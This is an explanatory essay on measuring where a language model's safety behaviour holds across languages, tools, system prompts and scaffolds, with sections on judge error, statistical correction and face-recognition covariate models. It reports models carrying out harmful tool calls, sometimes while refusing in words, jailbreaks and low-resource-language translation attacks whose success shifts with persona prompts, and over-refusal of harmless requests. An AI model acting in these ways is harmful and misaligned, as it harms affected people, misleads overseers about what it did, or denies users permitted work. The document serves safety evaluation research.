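# Mapping the operating envelope within which a model's safety behavior holds

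## What an operating envelope is and why one safety score is not enough

A language model's operating envelope is the set of deployment conditions in which tests have shown that it breaks its safety policy no more often than a stated limit. These conditions include the language people write in, the length of the text the model processes, the tools it can call, the role its instructions assign, and the kind of work it does. Developers train models to decline harmful requests and publish scores for how reliably they do so, but the same model's reliability can change a great deal across conditions.

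In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, 21 generic workplace tools and asked it to set a hiring filter that would show only male candidates. In English, the model answered "I can't help with that request." and called no tool. In Hindi, under the same instructions in translation, it called the candidate-processing tool with gender set to male. One pair of outputs is weak evidence, but the gap also appears across the whole benchmark. Under instructions to refuse unethical requests, the model took the harmful action in 1.23% of English trials and 40.22% of Hindi trials. A language model translated the requests without systematic human review, so some of the gap may come from the wording. The differences between languages also don't always follow this pattern. The larger Llama-3.3-70B, given the same request under neutral instructions,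 applied the filter in English, Portuguese, Chinese and Hindi, but refused in Spanish.

### The basic terms

A refusal is a response that declines a request. Harmful compliance means carrying out a harmful request, in words or through a tool. A model can do both at once. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which Google's Gemma-3-27B writes that it cannot pull a patient's record without a proper access request, and in the same turn calls the record tool with protected health information switched on. A policy violation is any response or action that breaks the stated safety policy, so the Gemma transcript counts as one despite the refusal. The violation rate is the share of responses or actions that break the policy.

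Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Evaluators need to report it beside the violation rate, because a model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero. The two can also change separately between model versions. In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a system card is a developer's report of a model's test results), Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity tests the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also over-refused more. The attack success rate is a separate measure, the share of deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards that succeed.

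Other terms describe what surrounds the model. The system prompt is the set of instructions that the deployer gives before the user speaks. A scaffold is software around the model that splits tasks, calls tools or routes outputs. Most deployers can change only these parts. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a typical team that picks a model from a catalogue, wraps it in a system prompt and some connecting code, and cannot retrain it.

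A covariate is any measurable feature of the deployment that may change the outcome, such as language or context length, and a condition is one combination of such features. An interaction occurs when the effect of one covariate depends on the level of another. The effect may differ only in size. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests, once in ordinary conversation and once with tools and an instruction to act through them. Refusal rates fell in all eight models, from 94% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B but only from 94% to 78% in Gemma-4-12B.

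They can also reverse the direction of an effect. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models inside a scaffold that breaks a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the model and merges the answers. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the scaffold lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 percentage points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. The scaffold also dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the sub-questions, so these shifts combine a change in behavior with a change in what the test measured. Someone who knew only that a deployment used this scaffold could not have predicted whether measured safety would rise or fall.

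### What an average conceals

Published summaries tend to compress safety results into a few general statements. In the summary of its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model kept high harmless-response rates on single-turn harmful requests and had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Such statements are useful for comparing one release with the next, but much less useful to a deployer whose setting differs from the test.

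Suppose a model has a violation rate of 0.5% in nine conditions and 20% in a tenth.

| | Violation rate | Equal use | Bad condition rare | Bad condition common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good conditions | 0.5% each | 90% of use | 99% of use | 50% of use |
| One bad condition | 20% | 10% of use | 1% of use | 50% of use |
| Average over all use | | 2.45% | 0.70% | 10.25% |

If all ten conditions are used equally, the average violation rate is 2.45%, which is about five times the rate in the nine good conditions and an eighth of the rate in the bad one. A buyer who required an average below 3% would accept this model, even though one in five responses in the tenth condition would contain a violation.

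The other columns show that the average also depends on how often each condition occurs. The average is the sum of each condition's violation rate multiplied by its share of use, and the deployment determines those shares. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures as the failure probability times the number of queries, assuming operating conditions stay fixed. By this calculation, the model in the table would produce about 7,000 violations in a million queries for one customer and more than 100,000 for another.

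*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often models attempted forbidden tool calls in six regulated fields. Under a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs overall, but the rate was 98% in human resources and 49% in infrastructure operations. The system prompt mattered as much as the field. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs under the neutral prompt, 73% when the prompt added a safety reminder, and 16% when it encouraged tool use. Most of the scenarios used manipulative framing, so these rates are worse than ordinary users would see, but the relevant result here is how much they differ between conditions.

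Some models vary very little, at least along the dimensions researchers have tried. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have a mean safety score of 1.00 both in English and over all four languages tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from 0.65 in English to 0.53 over all four. English supplies a quarter of the pooled prompts, so the mean over the other three languages is lower still, at about 0.49.

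The share of variation that comes from conditions depends on which conditions researchers vary. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) identifies deployment condition as the dominant source of variation in both accuracy and safety. Gringras found that the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. But a share of variance is an average, and two models in the same scaffold still differed by 35.6 points. Gringras also estimated the dependability of a single composite safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to show whether the composite is nearly worthless or rather good, which makes it a poor basis for deciding on a deployment.

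### From a score to a set of conditions

Engineers in older fields assess a system for particular uses and conditions rather than in general. Regulators approve an aircraft for a range of speeds and loads. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that aviation authorities certify a particular design against specific requirements, and that no standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle. Makers of automated cars use the term "operational design domain" for the stated conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose AI models have no such domain, and that without one, the number of possible applications makes their risk intractable to evaluate.

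Formally, let *x* be one condition, say Hindi, 100,000 tokens of context (a token is a word or a piece of one) and tools on. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a response in that condition violates the policy, for requests drawn from a stated pool. The pool must be stated because prompts that lead to violations in one condition may not do so in another. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models translated versions of the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages, and the safety judgments agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time.

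Nobody observes *p*(*x*) directly. A tester observes some number of violations in *n* trials and calculates from them an upper confidence bound *U*(*x*), by a method that gives a value at or above the true rate in, for example, 95% of repeated experiments. The envelope at limit *t* is then

*E*(*t*) = { *x* : *U*(*x*) ≤ *t* },

the set of all conditions whose upper bound is no higher than the limit.

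The definition uses the bound instead of the estimate because the bound accounts for how many trials were run. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% bound after *n* such trials is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which gives *U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The bound is 26% after 10 clean trials, 1% after 299, and 0.1% after 2,995. The estimate is 0% in all three cases, so a definition based on estimates would treat them the same, and a developer could enlarge the envelope by running fewer trials.

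With no trials, no violation rate can be ruled out, so the bound is 100%. An untested condition therefore lies outside the envelope at any limit below 100%. A condition is outside when nobody has shown that its violation rate is low enough. This includes conditions that no one has tried as well as those with bad results, so being outside does not mean that a condition is dangerous.

In small tests, the upper bound can be far above the measured rate. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts in five other languages. The highest rate the paper discusses, 24% for one group of Yoruba prompts, comes from six unsafe responses and has an upper bound of about 43%. The paper warns against relying on any one percentage. Even the English result has an upper bound of 3.9% by the formula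 above, so English would fall outside an envelope with a limit of 1%.

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but in safety tests they often are not. Three of the 30 models that Bonás and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, produced no harmful action in 6,480 trials each. Each combination of language and system prompt had 648 of those trials, made up of 108 scenarios in six versions that differ only in the social pressure on the model. If all 648 trials are independent, the bound for one combination is 0.46%. If the six versions of a scenario always have the same outcome, there are only 108 independent trials and the bound is 2.7%. With a limit of 1%, whether the combination falls inside the envelope depends on which of these assumptions is used.

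Two difficulties are that tests reuse the same scenarios and that there are so many combinations to test. Mixed-effects models help with both. They are regressions that separate the effects of named conditions from the peculiarities of individual test subjects or prompts. Biometrics researchers have used them this way to study how conditions affect face recognition.

### Ordinary variation and deliberate attack

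So far *p*(*x*) describes people who don't try to get around the model's safety behavior. Some of them ask for harmful things, as in the hiring example, but they ask plainly. An attacker rewrites the request until something works, and may also choose the condition. The average over conditions is then no longer meaningful, because a competent attacker will use the worst condition they can reach. Khlaaf makes a related distinction between safety, which concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security, which concerns what hostile surroundings do to the system.

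In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) expressed the attack success rate as a function of the model, the attack and the state that earlier instructions had put the model in. They tested seven open models with the default setting and with five system prompts that each described a personality and had no bearing on safety. Plain harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time in all six conditions, so they revealed no difference between the conditions.

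The results changed when the researchers added a jailbreak, a prompt built to get around a model's safeguards. They prepared each attack against the default setting and reused it unchanged. One attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 2% of the time by default and 58% of the time when the system prompt described a conscientious personality. The same personality raised the success rate of a second attack on that model by four percentage points and did not raise that of a third. Some attacks became less successful. One attack on Llama-3.1-8B worked 54% of the time by default but only 2% of the time under one of the personalities.

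Testing only plain requests would have missed all of these differences, and testing one attack in the default setting would have missed most of them. The envelope for ordinary use is therefore different from the envelope under a specific attack, and a condition can be inside the first but far outside the second.

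## Measuring the outcome: refusals, harmful answers and errors by the judge

Every violation rate depends on how each trial is labeled. So far we have treated these labels as correct, but most come from a judge (a model or classifier that marks responses as safe or unsafe), and judges make mistakes. If they make more mistakes in one condition than in another, a map of the operating envelope will show differences that don't exist.

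### What to record for each trial

The simplest measure is whether the model refused. But a response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, because the model misunderstood the request or gave a useless answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, sent them to three open models and translated the replies into English. They read 50 replies from one model, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 merely translated the request back.

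A refusal doesn't rule out harm either. Cartagena and Teixeira scored words and actions separately, searching the final message for refusal phrases and applying fixed rules to the names and arguments of tool calls. Even with a safety reminder in the system prompt, all six models sometimes refused in words but made a forbidden call, in 219 runs altogether. A count of zero would not have been reassuring by itself, since a model that made forbidden calls without ever refusing would also score zero.

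A useful record therefore has separate entries for refusal, harmful text and harmful action, and often one for severity. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used five levels: explicit refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations, and full compliance. The last three counted as harmful. Raters judged whether the model complied, so malicious code that would not run could still count. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring rubric, instead measures how useful an answer looks. It scores refusals zero and rates everything else from 1 to 5 for specificity and convincingness, then rescales the sum to between 0 and 1. An answer rated 2 and 3 gets 0.375, below the usual threshold of 0.5, although it might well count as partial compliance on the five-level scale. Testers have to choose a definition before they measure anything, because *p*(*x*) differs between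 the two definitions.

### How far the scoring methods disagree

Early jailbreak studies used keyword matching, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases. This takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same response. Other researchers used toxicity classifiers, which detect offensive language but miss dangerous answers written in neutral prose. Newer methods use a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model with written instructions. Human raters, who are slow and expensive, usually supply the reference labels.

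An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the scoring method. Nguyen and colleagues scored their translation attack on 150 combinations of request and model. Its success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a model judge following the StrongREJECT instructions. The attack ranked first of eight by the first two methods and last by the third. The classifier was more lenient than the judge on this attack but stricter on one based on fictional stories, which it scored at 0% compared with the judge's 37.3%. The study does not have human labels for all these responses, so it cannot settle which method was right in general, but the 31 replies that only translated the request suggest that keyword matching was badly wrong about the translation attack.

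*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators with human labels on two sets of English prompt-response pairs, one of 400 and one of 330. The best evaluator, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human label in 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successful. JADES's creators also built the first dataset, which may favor JADES. The JailbreakBench evaluator, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, reached 85.5% accuracy on the second set, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were successful attacks. Most attacks in that set failed, so even a modest false-alarm rate produced many false alarms.

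*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse figures. It compares four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open models and finds average accuracy only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, which reached 88.3% on Mu's first dataset, was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose responses. People labeled only those that another judge had already flagged, and rated 1,437 of them, about 22%, as harmful. This excluded most ordinary refusals, which are easy to label. The figures are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary traffic, but they do show that a second judge is a poor check on the first one's alarms. The study also found groups of requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

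Researchers often validate a model judge by comparing its labels with another model's. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 label refusals and compared 538 of its labels with Claude Fable 5's, and the labels agreed 97.4% of the time. Two models from one developer may share errors, so this figure measures consistency more than accuracy.

False alarms do more damage when a study samples several responses to each request. Studies of attacks often count a request as a success for the attacker if the judge flags any of the responses as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, then 100 safe responses to one request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 to each of 50 unmodified harmful requests. Keyword matching counted all 50 requests as successes, and the model judge counted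 half.

A crude method such as keyword matching may still be good enough to rank very different models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) measured attack success across 79 models with both keyword matching and a model judge, and the two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.86. But mapping an envelope requires comparing each rate with a fixed limit, and two measures can correlate strongly even when one gives much higher rates than the other.

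### When judge error looks like an effect of the condition

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real violations it flags, and specificity is the share of safe responses it passes. If a model violates its policy in 2% of responses in both English and a second language, but the judge is less accurate in the second language, the measured violation rates can differ.

| | English | Second language |
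|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 2% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Violations flagged, per 1,000 responses | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Safe responses flagged, per 1,000 responses | about 10 of 980 | about 69 of 980 |
| Observed violation rate | 2.9% | 8.5% |

The observed rate is almost three times as high in the second language, although the model behaves identically in both. About four in five of the violations the judge flags in the second language are false alarms. Running more trials would only make the false difference look more certain. The usual accuracy check would not raise much concern, since the judge classifies 92.7% of all responses in that language correctly. Even if the model had no violations in that language, the observed rate would be 7%, so the condition could never enter an envelope with a limit of 1%.

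*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about comparisons between AI systems, and shows that a judge can distort a comparison even when it is equally accurate on both systems. In the paper's example, half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On one system, the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the observed success rate is 60%. On the other, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the observed rate is 46%. The paper also cites a real case in which two judges often misread a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake that was rare with other models. A persona or tool format that changes how a model writes could plausibly cause similar errors.

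Errors by the judge are easiest to see when comparing languages. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), human annotators and model judges typically agreed more than 85% of the time on whether a model had complied or refused, but agreement was notably lower in Igbo. Even 85% agreement is not very reassuring when violations are rare, because if most of the disagreements are false alarms, the judge will report a violation rate near 15% in a condition with no violations.

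Researchers often don't check whether a model judge is reliable in the language it is judging. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual work or in languages with little training data. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English, where the check was least needed. Eight did not check the judge at all, including three that judged text in low-resource languages. One of the surveyed studies tested judges across 25 languages and found that their consistency was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

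### Correcting the observed rate

If testers know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards to the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for disease screening, where tests also miss some cases and raise false alarms. The derivation, set out for model judges in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), starts from the two sources of flagged responses. With *p* for the true violation rate and *q* for the observed one,

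*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For English this is (0.0288 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.94, and for the second language it is (0.0846 + 0.93 − 1) / 0.73. Both equal 2%, so the false difference disappears.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the uncorrected rate is too high whenever the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). That threshold is 17% for the English judge and 26% for the other. Safety testers mostly work with lower rates, so raw scores from judges like these will tend to make models look less safe than they are. A judge with very low sensitivity can make them look safer. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer transaction agents that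 caught about a fifth of the defects, and reported none in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed rate is zero, the correction formula gives zero or less, so it cannot recover what the judge missed.

The correction needs human labels, because sensitivity and specificity come from comparing the judge with a person on the same responses. It needs them in every condition, because using the English values for the second language gives a corrected rate of 7.9%, nearly as wrong as the raw 8.5%. Lee and colleagues show that testers can reuse one set of values on new data if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is truly good or bad. But language, writing style and length may also affect those errors.

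Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing one set of judge values can fail badly. The judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, but the statistics are the same for comparing two conditions. The first model was truly more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. With one set of judge values for both models, the corrected estimate was that the first model was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. Using separate values for each model removed the confident error, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

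The interval grows because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, called Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe responses equally often. In Fiedler's biology test, *J* was 0.09 for one model's answers. Dividing by *J* multiplies any error in the numerator by 1/*J*, including the error from estimating specificity on a limited number of human labels, which more machine-labeled trials don't reduce.

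In the two-language example, suppose testers want an upper 95% bound of 3% on the true rate, which is 2%. The table gives the approximate number of human labels they need in each language if they label randomly chosen responses and the judge has scored an unlimited number of responses.

| Method | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, no judge | 530 | 530 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 330 | 3,400 |
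| Prediction-powered estimate | 200 | 460 |

In the second language, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs six times as many human labels as ignoring the judge. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem. It adjusts the violation rate in the human-labeled sample by the difference between the judge's rate on the full test and its rate on that sample, and gives the adjustment little weight if the judge is poor. Fiedler found that it worked best of the methods compared, although it still overstated the first model's lead on the biology questions. Collecting 460 labels in each of 100 conditions would still require 46,000 labels, which few testers can afford.

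The corrected estimate also needs an upper bound before anyone compares it with a limit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen formula with a specificity of 0.968 and sets the result to zero whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%. That zero is only an estimate, as is a zero from a run of clean trials. The study calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling both the data and the judge's error rates, so the intervals include the uncertainty about the judge.

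### Modeling the judge and the outcome together

Testers can also put the judge's errors into the same statistical model as the conditions. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed this approach at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The aim, according to the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, is to assess the grader and answer the main research question at the same time. Their regression predicts each score from both the item and the grader, human or machine. Their examples compare two language models on a ten-point scale. For yes/no safety labels in several conditions, the equivalent is

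log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = baseline + condition + grader + (grader × condition).

The left side is the log-odds of an unsafe label, a scale on which effects add. The last term is an interaction, which measures how much more the judge raises the log-odds, relative to human graders, in one condition than in another. In the two-language example, human graders label 2% of answers unsafe in both languages, so the effect of language is zero. The judge raises the log-odds by 0.37 in English and by 1.51 in the second language, so the interaction is 1.14. If the data contained only the judge's labels, the regression would attribute the same 1.14 to language. No statistical model can separate the effect of language from the difference in the judge's errors without some human labels in both languages.

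Dubois and colleagues improve on separate corrections by sharing information across graders. They treat each grader's leniency as a draw from a distribution, one for people and another for machines, so the estimate for a grader with few labels also uses the other graders' labels. They can add response length to the model to see whether a grader favors long answers, and individual questions to see where graders disagree. They also simulate how well the graders would agree if each one's general harshness were removed, which separates consistent bias from noise.

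The examples all use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how well it performs on real safety tests. A simple grader term also has a weakness when violations are rare. The second-language judge turns a true rate of 2% into 8.5%, but it turns a true rate of 20% into 21.6%, a shift of only 0.10 in log-odds. A shift learned in a safe condition will therefore be wrong in a dangerous one, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Including sensitivity and specificity directly in the model would avoid this problem.

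### Why harmless requests belong in the test

Even with perfect labels, a low violation rate can have several explanations. The model may recognize harmful requests and decline them, it may decline nearly everything, or it may be unable to do the task. Gupta and colleagues found that Command R, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, made unsafe tool calls on only 11% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the five models they tested under ordinary prompts. But it called tools on only 11% of those requests, and every call was unsafe. On harmless requests it called a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B, so part of its apparent safety came from a reluctance or inability to use tools.

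To separate these cases, testers can add a matched harmless request, which has the same subject, language, length and tools as the harmful one but asks for something the policy allows. A model that refuses the harmful version and completes the harmless one distinguishes between them. A model that refuses both is over-refusing. If a model gives confused or irrelevant answers to both, it lacks the ability to do the task, and its low violation rate may not last, because a later version that understands the language or the tools better could comply.

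Harmless requests also test the scoring rules. Cartagena and Teixeira included 3,887 runs with legitimate requests to check how often their rules flagged permitted actions. Gupta and colleagues' rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools, depending on the model. Some of those runs may contain real violations that nobody asked for, and others may be false alarms. With a limit of 1%, someone has to read them to tell which are which.

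## How face recognition researchers modeled the effect of conditions

Once testers have labeled their trials, they need to estimate how much each condition changes the violation rate. Face recognition researchers had a similar problem in the 2000s. Evaluations gave one accuracy figure per algorithm for a whole set of photographs, although the people, cameras and lighting varied within the set. Ross Beveridge, Geof Givens and Bruce Draper of Colorado State University, working with Jonathon Phillips of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built statistical models to find out which of these differences affected accuracy.

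Face recognition researchers mostly studied verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. An algorithm gives each pair a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold. The verification rate is the share of same-person pairs it accepts, and the false accept rate is the share of different-person pairs it accepts. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a verification rate means little unless the tester also states the false accept rate.

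The conditions in which photographs were taken could greatly affect error rates. Phillips, Flynn and colleagues (2009), in *Overview of the Multiple Biometrics Grand Challenge*, give results from NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test 2006 at a false accept rate of 0.001. With well-controlled photographs, algorithms could reject as few as 0.8% of same-person pairs. With photographs taken in hallways or outdoors, the better algorithms rejected between 12% and 38%.

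### Building the model

A verification rate describes a set of people, so it can't be matched to one person's age or glasses. *Linear and Generalized Linear Models for Analyzing Face Recognition Performance* (Beveridge, 2006) considers using similarity scores instead. Each comparison has its own score, which ordinary regression can predict, but a change in the score doesn't show whether the algorithm got the answer right. The paper therefore models the outcome of each comparison, which is 1 if the algorithm verifies the person and 0 if it doesn't. The model estimates *p*, the probability that the outcome is 1.

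A straight line fitted to *p* would eventually predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Logistic models avoid this by predicting the log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can take any value. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2, and 99% has 4.6. In one of Beveridge's examples, on identification, the algorithm has to rank the right person first among many. The estimated chance of success was 91.6% for young men with a certain set of features and 95.1% for older men with the same features. Being older added 0.58 to the log-odds. The same 0.58 would raise a 50% chance to 64%, so a constant effect in log-odds can be small or large in percentage points.

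The 0.58 is a fixed effect, the estimated influence of a named covariate level. Fixed effects are added together unless the data show an interaction. Givens, Beveridge and colleagues (2004), in *Using a generalized linear mixed model to study the configuration space*, found an interaction when they varied the settings of one algorithm. Changing the settings improved recognition only for people whose photographs were in the algorithm's training data. An analysis without the interaction would have shown an average benefit from the new settings that people outside the training data would not get.

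Some people are also harder to recognize than others under any conditions. Researchers rarely care who these people are, because they want to predict results for people they haven't tested. They give each person a random effect, a deviation drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, and estimate how widely the deviations spread. A regression with both fixed and random effects is a mixed-effects model, and the version for yes/no outcomes is a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM. With two covariates, setting and face size, it looks like this:

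log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *μ* + *α* · outdoors + *β* · size + *γ* · outdoors · size + *u*

Here *μ* is the log-odds for an average-sized face indoors, and "outdoors" is 1 for outdoor photographs and 0 for indoor ones. Size is measured in standard deviations from the average. The coefficient *α* is the effect of being outdoors, *β* is the effect of size indoors, and *γ* is the extra effect of size outdoors. The last term, *u*, is the person's random effect, with variance *σ*². The group's own models had more covariates and a term for the false accept rate.

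The following table uses the invented values *μ* = 2.2, *α* = −1.35, *β* = 0.2 and *γ* = 0.6. The small and large faces are one standard deviation below and above the average, and the harder person has *u* = −1.

| Estimated chance of verification | Small face | Average face | Large face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, typical person | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Outdoors, typical person | 51% | 70% | 84% |
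| Indoors, harder person | 73% | 77% | 80% |
| Outdoors, harder person | 28% | 46% | 66% |

Moving from a small to a large face raises the typical person's probability of being recognized by 4 percentage points indoors and 33 outdoors. The typical person's probability is not the same as the population average. If *σ* is 1, the 90% in the top row corresponds to a population average of about 87%, because people who are hard to recognize fall further below 90% than easy ones rise above it. A published limit should state whether it refers to the typical person or the population average.

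### Why many photographs of one person are not many people

The random effect also prevents false precision. Suppose a tester calculates a verification rate of 81% from 110,514 pairs of photographs of 345 people, about 320 pairs per person. Treating every pair as independent would give a 95% margin of error of 0.2 percentage points, which is too small because a face that is hard to match in one pair will probably be hard to match in the next.

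When each person contributes *m* outcomes with correlation *ρ* between any two, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. In this example, even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by about 33. The 110,514 pairs then carry as much information as about 3,400 independent ones, and the margin of error is 1.3 points. Comparisons between groups of people, such as men and women, become much less precise, because 320 pairs of photographs of one woman provide information about only that woman.

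Accounting for the person can instead make estimates more precise when a covariate varies within a person. If the same people appear indoors and outdoors, the model can compare each person's results in the two settings, so differences between people no longer obscure the effect of the setting. Variation among people was a dominant source of variability in the 2004 study, and Givens and colleagues credit the random effect for person with revealing effects that this variation might otherwise have masked.

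A random effect for each person may still leave out some of the dependence between comparisons. Colorado State University's *Face Recognition Grand Challenge Study* describes a dataset with 128 pairs per person, made by matching 16 photographs with 8 others. A bad photograph among the 8 would spoil 16 comparisons. A single term per person doesn't capture the added similarity between comparisons that share a photograph.

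### The Vendor Test study

The group's best-known result comes from the 2006 Vendor Test. They published it in 2008 as *Focus on Quality, Predicting FRVT 2006 Performance*. *Preliminary Covariate Analysis Results for a Fusion of Three FRVT 2006 Algorithms* (Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues, 2007) sets out the main findings. The data were the same as in the example above, with 110,514 pairs of photographs and 345 people. Each pair had one photograph taken under controlled lighting and one taken less carefully, indoors or outdoors. The researchers combined the scores of three leading algorithms into a single score, which had a verification rate of 0.81 at a false accept rate of 0.001.

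The covariates included gender, race, age, glasses, setting, and face size, which the researchers measured as the distance between the eyes in the image. They also calculated a "face region in focus measure" by adding up the strength of the edges inside an ellipse around the face. Edges are places where brightness changes sharply, so the researchers expected a well-focused photograph to score high.

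The strongest results came from an interaction between setting, face size and the focus measure in both photographs. The estimated probability of verification ranged from about 0.70 to above 0.95 indoors, and from about 0.10 to about 0.90 outdoors. The focus measure deserved the most attention indoors, and face size did outdoors. An operator who knew only the overall rate of 0.81 would not have known that verification failed about nine times in ten under the worst outdoor conditions, or that larger faces were the main remedy.

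Unexpectedly, photographs with low focus scores, which should have been the blurry ones, were easier to match. Beveridge, Givens and colleagues (2008), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2006 Experiment 4 Covariate Study*, asked whether the focus measure captured image quality, or whether the effect came from some other feature of the environment or a quirk of the algorithms.

### Deciding which effects to act on

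With so many outcomes, trivial differences can be statistically significant. The researchers therefore also set a threshold for practical significance, focusing on effects that changed the result for at least 2 in 100 people. The right threshold depends on the task. Two percentage points is a modest change in a verification rate of 81%, but the same increase in a language model's violation rate, from 0.5% to 2.5%, would take it well past a 1% limit.

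A fitted model will return a probability for any combination of covariates, including combinations absent from the data. The researchers therefore marked the region containing about 95% of their data and interpreted the model's predictions only inside it. If very small faces with very strong edges hardly ever appear indoors, the indoor estimate for them assumes that the log-odds keep changing at the same rate beyond the data. Under the same rule, an operating envelope would not include a condition unlike anything tested just because a fitted model predicts a low violation rate there.

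The researchers also asked whether each covariate was measurable, predictive and actionable. Face size has all three properties. Software can count the pixels between the eyes before attempting a match, the count predicts failure outdoors, and a photographer can step closer. Age and race may predict failure too, but an operator can't change them. They still belong in the model, because leaving them out may distort the estimated effects of other covariates, and because the operator needs to know whom the errors affect.

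Edge density, the researchers' later name for the focus measure, was measurable and predictive, but nobody knew how to act on it. Phillips, Flynn and colleagues describe a follow-up on the same photographs that tested two possible explanations for its effect, focus and lighting. The researchers noticed that photographs with strong edges often showed people outdoors in harsh sunlight. They built a better measure of focus and a measure of how much the light came from the side. They then fitted models with lighting alone, edge density alone, both, or neither, and compared how well each predicted which pairs would fail.

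Lighting explained the edge-density effect. Once a model included lighting, the estimated effect of edge density nearly vanished, and adding it made almost no difference to the model's predictions. Adding focus made no difference either, even when the researchers let its effect depend on the lighting. The estimated probability of verification fell from about 0.95 with light from the front to about 0.65 with the strongest side light.

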